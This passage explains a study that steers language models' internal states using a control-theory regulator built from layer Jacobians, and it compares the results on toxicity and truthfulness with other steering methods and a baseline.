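where A(l) is the layer's Jacobian and p(l) is the vector that the controller adds. At each layer they also take the average state for desired prompts minus the average for undesired ones, scaled to length 1. Call this direction v(l). The controller tries to bring the state's component along v(l) to a target value b(l), using

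p(l) = (b(l) − v(l)·h(l)) · K(l)·v(l).

The added vector is larger when the state is further from its target. The matrix K(l) comes from the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from control theory that minimises a weighted sum of the squared deviations and the squared size of the interventions. The method works backwards from the last layer, so K(l) accounts for how later layers change a deviation. If they will double it, for example, a smaller correction now may be enough.

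The method computes K(l) only once, so it needs A(l) to be similar for different texts. In Gemma-2-2B, Skifstad and colleagues compared the leading output directions of 50 Jacobians at each layer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers. In the middle layers it was about 0.5 for prompts on the same subject and lower for unrelated ones, so "linear" describes these layers least well.

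They compared their method with six published steering methods on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They also built a baseline, S-PID, which has the same targets but corrects errors without the Jacobians. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations (lower is better) and a truthfulness score (higher is better), which is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

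| Model and test | No steering | Best published method | S-PID | With Jacobians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 4.16 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, toxicity | 5.14 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, toxicity | 3.26 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, toxicity | 3.72 | 1.62 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | 48.6 | 63.5 | 58.3 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, truthfulness | 46.2 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 63.6 |
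| Qwen-2.5-14B, truthfulness | 53.2 | 71.6 | 61.5 | 76.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, truthfulness | 55.3 | 55.9 | 78.5 | 84.7 |

(For the 32-billion-parameter model, the table covers only two of the published methods.)

The controller with Jacobians did best in every row. It reduced toxic output by a factor of 17 to 43 in these four models, somewhat less than the factor of 30 to 50 that Skifstad and colleagues state. But steering Gemma away from toxicity also raised the perplexity of its text from 9.0 to 12.3, and steering the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model towards truthfulness lowered its MMLU score from 82.8% to 75.4%.

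The comparison with S-PID is the most relevant to the path description, because both controllers have the same targets. The Jacobians seem to help a lot in some cases, such as truthfulness in Qwen-2.5-14B. In two of the eight rows, toxicity in Qwen-2.5-32B and truthfulness in Llama-3-8B, the difference between the controllers is smaller than the reported uncertainty. The controllers also differ in how they turn an error into a correction, so the Jacobians may not explain all of the improvement.

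A closer test would keep the regulator but replace every A(l) with the identity matrix, which assumes that later layers carry a deviation forward unchanged. If the real Jacobians still did better, their advantage would come from capturing how the layers transform the deviation. Assigning the real Jacobians to the wrong layers would show whether their order matters.
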